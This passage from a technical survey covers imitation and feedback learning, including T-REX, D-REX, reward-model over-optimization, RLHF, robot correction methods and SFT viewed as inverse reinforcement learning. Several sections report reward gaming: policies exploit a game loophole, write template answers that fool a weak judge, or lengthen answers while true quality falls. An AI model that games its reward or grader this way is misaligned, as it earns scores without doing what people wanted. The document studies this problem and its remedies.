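Ordinary IRL finds a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, whereas T-REX finds one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Suppose three people drive a kart at 20, 30 and 40 miles per hour, and the faster drives rank higher. A reward that increases with speed fits this ranking and predicts that 60 would be better still. That may be right, but the kart may also run off the track at that speed.

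In tests on eight Atari games, T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations per game, which came from a partly trained program and were ranked by their true scores. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. In Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted true scores poorly, but the learner still found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. When human beginners gave the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best one in three of five games.

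### D-REX: making the ranking automatically

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for human rankings. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrations and then deliberately worsens the cloned policy by making it take a random action with probability ε. In the Atari tests, D-REX played 20 games at each of five values of ε, from 0.02 to 1, and ranked games with less noise above games with more. T-REX then learned a reward from this ranking.

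The table shows the scores of both methods, which used different demonstrations. Each result is the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
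| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX also beat the best demonstration on two simulated robot tasks, by 77% and 418%. Its Q\*bert score came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Noise often makes a game end sooner, so D-REX might only have learned to reward survival. To check this, the researchers trained a policy that earned one point for every step, and D-REX outperformed it in every game except Pong.

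They also proved that a learner is certain to surpass the demonstrations if

V\* − V_D > 2e/(1 − γ) + δ.

V\* is the best possible return, V_D is the demonstrations' average return, and e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. δ is the largest difference in feature totals between the learner's policy and the best one. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the guarantee applies only if the demonstrations fall more than two points short of the best return, so a poor demonstrator is easier to surpass than a good one.

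Later work has found weaknesses in learning from rankings. For example, the Beam Rider reward learned with Bayesian REX favored doing nothing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proved that methods like T-REX and D-REX can keep a fixed amount of error even when the demonstrations contain enough information to recover the goal almost exactly. The paper's alternative method keeps every reward under which each demonstrator is at most a stated amount below the best. It also works when demonstrators are equally good at different things and no one can rank them, but it requires knowing how far below the best each demonstrator might be.

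### When judging is easier than doing

People can often rank attempts that they couldn't have produced. Brown, Goo and colleagues also had online workers compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The majority's choices matched the true scores for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Suppose the quality of a learner's attempts follows a normal distribution. The best of 16 attempts is then, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who can identify that attempt has a much better example than the learner usually produces, even if they couldn't perform the task themselves. Training can then make such attempts more common.

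This fails when the judge can't detect what is wrong with an attempt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions, with a weaker language model judging the answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model graded answers to separate test questions, but its grades didn't affect training. On the medical test, the scores from both judges rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then declined from a peak of 31.2%, while the weaker judge's kept rising to 72%. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points.

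The trained model seemed to have learned template-like answers, which can satisfy criteria such as "well-organized" regardless of their content. Both judges were programs, but a person who can't check a medical claim has the same problem. Collecting more judgments from that person won't help if the person misses the same flaw every time.

### Finding the errors in a learned reward

Even when the judge is right, a reward model fitted to a limited number of judgments contains errors, and optimization tends to find them. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers to a question. The original policy gives them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the reward model scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly but overrates the rare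 one. As before, the best policy under a penalty of weight λ multiplies each original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales:

| Penalty weight λ | Share of the rare answer | Predicted reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, the learner mostly moves from the mediocre answer to the good one. With a weaker penalty, it moves to the bad answer that the reward model overrates. Predicted reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization. It is a form of reward gaming, in which a learner scores well without doing what people wanted.

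Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a large reward model in place of human judges, because enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized answers against those. When a program generated many answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the large model's score followed

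R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original policy, and α and β depend on the small model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned little.

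*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning curve to direct preference optimization and similar methods. The problem persists in newer systems. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model's accuracy on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its training reward rose. By the end, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On the 320 test questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only four wrong answers into correct ones.

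Errors in a reward cause this decline when they favor particular kinds of behavior. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount, which does no harm because the order of the answers stays the same.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to keep collecting judgments as the learner changes. In three of Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games, learners exploited the errors of a frozen reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle of comparisons, reward modeling and policy training four times, using a larger reward model as the judge. After one round, the true score collapsed when the policy moved far from where it started. Later rounds prevented the collapse, and training each reward model on all the comparisons collected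 so far worked best. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. With human judges, each round would also take more of their time.

Another approach is to use a conservative reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models and combining their scores. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 5, 5 and 6, and a strange one 9, 8 and 1. The strange answer has the higher average, but the ordinary one wins if the program uses each answer's lowest score. Using the lowest score protects against errors that the models don't share, but it may reject a good new idea that one model scores too low. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, averaging the models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. Using the lowest score worked much better with larger reward models and nearly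 matched training on all the data.

Yang and colleagues instead removed a random 30% or 50% of the judge's criteria at each training step, so that the learner couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. This required no extra judgments. In the largest model's science test, the stronger judge's score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

The most common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original policy, which is usually a clone of the demonstrations. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. In the three-answer example, a penalty weight of 0.1 kept the bad answer to 9%. The same penalty would also have kept that answer to 9% if it had been excellent, with a true quality of 1. The penalty depends only on how unusual an answer is under the original policy, so it limits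 rare good answers as much as rare bad ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much this costs. They assume that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that people make M comparisons in advance. If the policy's divergence from the original is at most K, its average gain in true quality is at most

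σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Picking the best of 16 answers has a divergence of about 1.84, so the limit is 1.92σ, close to the actual gain of about 1.8σ. Doubling the limit would require four times the divergence.

Relaxing the penalty helps only while there are enough comparisons. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit set by the data only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model, the best achievable quality grew at about the predicted rate. The theory doesn't cover comparisons that people choose in response to the learner's progress.

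With fresh comparisons, a learner could go further by starting each round from its latest policy instead of the cloned one and measuring the penalty from there. When Wolf and colleagues tried this, policies that had over-optimized in an early round failed to recover. Returning to the cloned policy each round was the most reliable choice, but it limited how much a learner could build on earlier rounds. Policies that started partway between the two improved steadily, especially with a larger reward model, but after four rounds they had not caught up with those that restarted from the cloned policy.

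## What feedback adds to large sets of demonstrations in robots and language models

Feedback can be expected to improve a policy that has cloned only a few demonstrations. But the largest robot models start from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and many language models start from hundreds of thousands of written answers, so feedback has to help more than additional demonstrations would. Adding feedback usually means that the learner gets a new kind of signal, trains on its own attempts, and has more data, all at once. Any of these changes could explain an improvement, so interpreting a result requires knowing what the experiment held fixed.

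### How π\*0.6 learns from its own attempts

Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a plain account of a robot system of that name, explains the motivation. With demonstrations alone, it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time or to work as fast as a person. The company's training method, Recap, therefore adds corrections and practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in the paper *π\*0.6*:

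1. People demonstrate many tasks on many kinds of robots, for tens of thousands of hours in total.
2. A program trains a value function on the recordings. This network looks at the camera images and the instruction and predicts how many steps remain until the robot finishes.
3. The program uses these predictions to label each short block of actions "positive" if it made more progress than a threshold for that task, and "negative" otherwise.
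4. The policy trains on all the blocks, good and bad, with the label as an extra input.
5. For one particular task, such as making espresso, the policy clones further demonstrations, all labeled positive.
6. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator also takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
7. The program retrains the value function on all the data for the task, relabels the robot's own actions, and retrains the policy. Steps 6 and 7 can then repeat.

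When the robot works alone, its input always asks for positive actions.

The labels depend on the advantage, which COACH also uses. Each step subtracts one point, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. Suppose the value function predicts −100, meaning the robot should need 100 more steps. If it predicts −85 after a block of ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = +5, because the robot did 15 steps' worth of work in ten. If the robot fumbled and the second prediction is −98, the advantage is −8. The advantage can locate a mistake whose effects only show up later. A robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle will struggle to insert it, but the prediction should drop when the robot grasps the holder.

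Suppose the robot picks up shirts by the collar 30% of the time and by a sleeve 70% of the time. If 80% of the collar grasps and 20% of the sleeve grasps get a positive label, then 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of all grasps are positive collar grasps and 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% are positive sleeve grasps. A policy that has learned this pattern chooses the collar 63% of the time when it is given the positive label as input. It can't choose a grasp that neither the robot nor a person has tried.

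### Where the robot's improvement came from

Amin and colleagues tested the system on a two-armed robot, with tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes. They compared the final policy with the same model after step 5, before it had practiced. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. In longer runs, it made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

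The robot did not always need corrections. For T-shirt folding, it learned only from its own attempts, which people labeled as successes or failures, and its successes per hour rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts. In another test, Amin and colleagues laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it incorrectly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again with labels but no corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

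A version trained on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's autonomous attempts, did worse than the full system at folding T-shirts and shorts. This supports the value of practice, but that version also had less data. In a more controlled test, two other reinforcement learning methods used the same data as the final policy. Both struggled to improve on the policy from step 5, so more data was not enough without a good way to learn from it.

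None of these tests compares the robot with one trained on an equal amount of new demonstrations instead. *Training in Deployment* (2026) makes that comparison for another system, in which a robot keeps learning as it works and people take over when necessary. On four real tasks, the system outperformed both its starting policy and a policy given an equal amount of new demonstrations. This is better evidence that a robot benefits from data on situations it reaches itself, but it doesn't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the robot's own attempts.

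Recap still needs people to label attempts, make corrections and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues describe its exploration as naive, because it relies on randomness in the policy and on human interventions to find new solutions. They chose the threshold and the treatment of corrections because these worked, without testing the alternatives systematically. They evaluated each policy in the setting where it had practiced, so part of the gain may not carry over to a different kitchen or factory.

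### Corrections that are only partly reliable

Recap labels every correction positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the robot's work. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyzes real interventions and finds that people step in when progress stalls and that their corrections are suboptimal. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots*, a 2026 deployment report, treats corrections as useful because they show how to recover from failures, but does not assume they are better than average.

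Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, treat a correction as more reliable in some joints than in others. A large cloned model stays frozen and proposes the next movements, and a small network adjusts them. Whenever a person takes over, the program stores both the proposal and the person's movement. A second network learns how people tend to change such a proposal, and how much their changes vary in each joint. Reinforcement learning then looks for adjustments that lead to success, while a constraint limits the average of

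(adjusted movement − predicted correction)² / σ²,

where σ is the spread of people's corrections in that joint. Suppose the robot departs from the predicted correction by two degrees in two joints. If σ is one degree in the first joint and three in the second, the terms are 4 and 0.44. The robot therefore has to follow people closely where they agree and can experiment where they don't. In a phone-charging task, the spread did differ by about a factor of three between joints.

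Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other methods that leave the cloned model frozen. RLT, which Physical Intelligence designed to learn delicate movements from minutes or hours of practice, uses corrections but doesn't model their reliability. DSRL uses no corrections during practice and changes the random noise from which the frozen model generates actions. For each real task, the robot had about 20 episodes of recorded corrections and 70 of practice. The table shows success rates:

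| Task | Cloned policy | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 93% | 58% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13% | 22% | 85% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 32% | 73% | 90% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 30% | 77% | 90% |
| Average | 39% | 42% | 58% | 91% |

BEE and RLT started from the same policy and had the same number of episodes, so the difference between them comes from how they used people's help and the robot's practice. RLT reached 97% on the charger when it had about three times as much practice. On the snack packet, training the adjusting network directly on people's corrections worked much worse than BEE. But Zhao and colleagues did not test how much the cloned policy would have improved with the same hours of new demonstrations, and they note that BEE's estimates of reliability are worse where corrections are sparse.

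### Corrections as preferences

*PreferenceFlow* (2026) describes a system that, like FlowPRO, turns corrections into comparisons. It compares the person's movement with the one the robot would have made from the same moment. A Bradley-Terry model learns a score from these pairs, and the score guides the robot's choice of movement without changing the underlying policy. On four real insertion tasks, the robot succeeded 90.5% of the time with this guidance and 69% without it.

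This system is simpler than BEE because it doesn't learn the long-term value of an action. However, it assumes that the person's whole movement is better than the robot's, while BEE allows for a correction that helps in one joint and is arbitrary in another. Their success rates are not comparable because the tasks and starting policies differed. The unguided policy did not learn from the interventions, so the gain of 21.5 points reflects both the preferences and the extra data.

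Comparisons don't always require a person. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) computes them from a small set of demonstrations. A program measures how far each attempt has followed a demonstration's sequence of images in the right order, then selects the clip in which this progress increased more. If progress goes from 0.2 to 0.5 in one clip and stays at 0.9 throughout another, the program selects the first, because its progress rose by 0.3 and the second's did not rise. Adding up the progress at every step would have selected the second clip, in which the robot achieved nothing new.

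On simulated manipulation tasks, training on these preferences worked better than further cloning. No person judged the attempts, so the improvement came from the robot's own experience and from information already in the demonstrations. Researchers have found something similar in language models.

### SFT followed by RLHF

Physical Intelligence argues that behavior cloning works better for language models than for robots, which suffer more from compounding error. Even so, language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is a large-scale case of using demonstrations to seed reinforcement learning.

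Zeng, Viano and colleagues illustrate demonstration and comparison data with a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite reply that apologizes and gives a new deadline. The comparison pairs it with a worse reply, which tells the student to say they were busy and the professor will have to deal with it. SFT makes the polite reply more probable, but doesn't use the rude one as an example of what to avoid.

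In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors wrote answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to each prompt. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the original had gone through neither stage, so this comparison doesn't show how much RLHF added to SFT.

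*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) cites the InstructGPT paper for the finding that RLHF often outperforms SFT alone. That comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because RLHF both adds people's judgments and trains the model on its own answers, often to prompts that have no written demonstration.

### Automatic checks are not human feedback

A program can compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. Either check gives feedback on the learner's own attempt. This isn't human feedback, because although a person may have written the problem and the test, nobody judges the attempt. Such checks are easy enough to run on a very large number of answers, but they only measure what the test covers.

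Robot researchers use both kinds. In BEE's experiments, an operator pressed a button when the charger was in its socket. For the cloth, a vision program measured its overlap with the target and counted more than 85% as a success. In π\*0.6, people judged whether clothes were folded neatly, a judgment that would be harder to program.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training sequence that combines these signals. The largest models are first trained to imitate worked solutions, then trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. After another round of supervised fine-tuning, a final stage of reinforcement learning uses automatic checks for some tasks and reward models for others, including one trained on human preferences. Human feedback is only one part of the training that follows the demonstrations, so an improvement from the whole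 sequence can't be credited to it alone.

The smaller Qwen3 models learn mainly from larger ones, first by cloning their answers and then from their feedback through on-policy distillation. The Qwen3 Technical Report compares this second step with reinforcement learning from automatic checks, starting both from the same cloned eight-billion-parameter model. On a set of competition math problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 55% to 68% in about 18,000 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74% in about 1,800.

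Both methods trained the student on its own answers, so the main difference was the training signal. A check of the final answer produces one result for thousands of tokens, while a teacher model provides a detailed signal for each one. But the teacher had been trained partly on automatic checks and human preferences, so distillation reduces the resources needed to pass on feedback but doesn't show that the feedback was unnecessary.

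### The reward inside a cloned language model

If practice explains much of the benefit of RLHF, a model might get some of that benefit without any new judgments. It would need a reward for its own answers, and some researchers argue that SFT already provides one. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that SFT is equivalent to IQ-Learn, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that learns the values of actions instead of learning the reward directly.

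Let s be the text so far and a the next token, and let Q and V be the values of actions and states from maximum-entropy IRL. A noisily rational writer then chooses tokens with log-probability

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The reward for a token is Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁), its value minus the value of what follows. For each demonstration, IQ-Learn maximizes the total of these rewards minus the value of the starting state:

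Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀).

By the previous equation, each term of the sum equals log π(aₜ | sₜ) + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁). When we add the terms, the −V(sₜ₊₁) in each one cancels the +V(sₜ₊₁) in the next. The value at the end of the text is zero, so the only value left is V(s₀), which cancels with the −V(s₀) outside the sum. This leaves Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ), which is what SFT maximizes.

The proof assumes that future rewards are not discounted, that the method puts no extra penalty on the rewards it infers, and that each action leads to a single next state. Language models meet the third condition because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text.

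The equivalence doesn't by itself give the model anything new to learn. The inferred reward is the log-probability of each token plus a shaping term, and the best noisily rational policy for that reward is the cloned policy from which the reward was inferred. To improve on SFT, a method has to change the reward or optimize it differently.

### Continuing in the direction of SFT

Li, Vu and colleagues reward each token by how much more probable it became during the second half of SFT:

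r̂ = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s),

where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through. In one example, they changed an overtime rate in a worked solution from 1.2 to 2.2 times normal pay. The wrong digit received a low reward, while most of the surrounding tokens were hardly affected.

This can take the model beyond SFT. Suppose two answers are equally probable halfway through SFT, and the first has a probability of 75% at the end. Its odds have gone from 1:1 to 3:1. If reinforcement learning then maximizes r̂ with a penalty of weight 1 for moving away from the SFT model, the best policy triples the odds again to 9:1, giving the first answer a probability of 90%. The model moves further in the direction the demonstrations had already moved it, which helps if that direction was right and makes things worse if it wasn't.

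Li, Vu and colleagues tested this on four models with four to eight billion parameters. All the methods used the same 100,000 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning used no new prompts. GPT-4o preferred the new model's answers to the SFT model's 55% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the set of prompts. SPIN, an earlier method that treats every demonstrated answer as better than the model's own, won 51% to 59% of its comparisons with SFT. When the researchers removed π_half from the reward, the new model's win rate against SFT fell to between 40% and 51%, because log-probabilities are never positive and the model could raise its reward by writing shorter answers.

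This is the clearest evidence that SFT leaves some of the information in demonstrations unused, since the demonstrations and prompts stayed the same and nobody supplied new judgments. The theoretical guarantee is weaker. If r̂ is wrong by at most e for any token, an increase of m in the predicted return guarantees only that the true return rises by at least m − 2He, where H is the length of the answer in tokens. For a 500-token answer and an error of at most 0.01 per token, the predicted return has to rise by more than 10 points to guarantee any increase in the true return.

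Zhang, Qiu and colleagues use a similar reward in Self-Rewarding PPO, but theirs compares the SFT model with the pre-trained model and scores whole answers. After SFT, their version of the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 30.0 on four benchmarks. Self-Rewarding PPO raised this average to 32.4, while SPIN lowered it to 28.3. Making three times as many passes through the demonstrations lowered it to 24.2, apparently because the model overfitted.

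Most of the gain was in conversation and following instructions. Accuracy on grade-school math rose only from 46.5% to 46.9%. Reinforcement learning also used prompts from a second dataset, without their answers, so the model trained on questions that SFT had not covered. The comparison shows that longer SFT can't replace this training, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the reward from the benefit of the new prompts.

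Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with an existing reward model trained on human preferences, but it improved another SFT model only slightly, and less than their own reward did. This suggests that preference data do not always add more, though a reward model trained on that SFT model's own answers might have done better than the existing one.

### PARED: learning what distinguishes the demonstrations

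Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, infer a separate reward that people can inspect. Their method, PARED, works like GAIL, except that the classifier uses only eight features of each answer: its length, five measures of its topic, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model.

The demonstrations were 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written for either adults or children. The learner was an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters. Another language model compared each trained version with the original, and the table gives the share of comparisons it won, excluding ties:

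| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% |
| SFT, then direct preference optimization | 82.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% |

Direct preference optimization trained the model to prefer the demonstrations to its stored answers. PARED instead had the model generate new answers to the same prompts, and it performed better, although the margins of error overlap slightly. With only 500 demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning alone won 57.9% of its comparisons and supervised fine-tuning followed by PARED won 65.5%, so the demonstrations were still useful after the model had been trained to imitate them.

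The model could also exploit this reward. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and then froze it, the model learned to write longer answers, which the classifier scored as more like demonstrations. The average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate was only 58.1%. Retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers kept the length near 650 tokens. The same over-optimization occurs with a frozen reward model of human preferences, so learning the reward from demonstrations doesn't avoid it.

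PARED requires no new human comparisons, but its reward does not come entirely from the demonstrations, because two of its features are another model's scores for the answers. In the main experiment, training the SFT model directly on those scores made it worse, so the demonstrations added information about how to use them. With Gemma, a model from another family, training directly on the scores after SFT worked better than using the reward inferred from the demonstrations. It won 75.9% of comparisons with the original model, while SFT followed by PARED won 61.8%.
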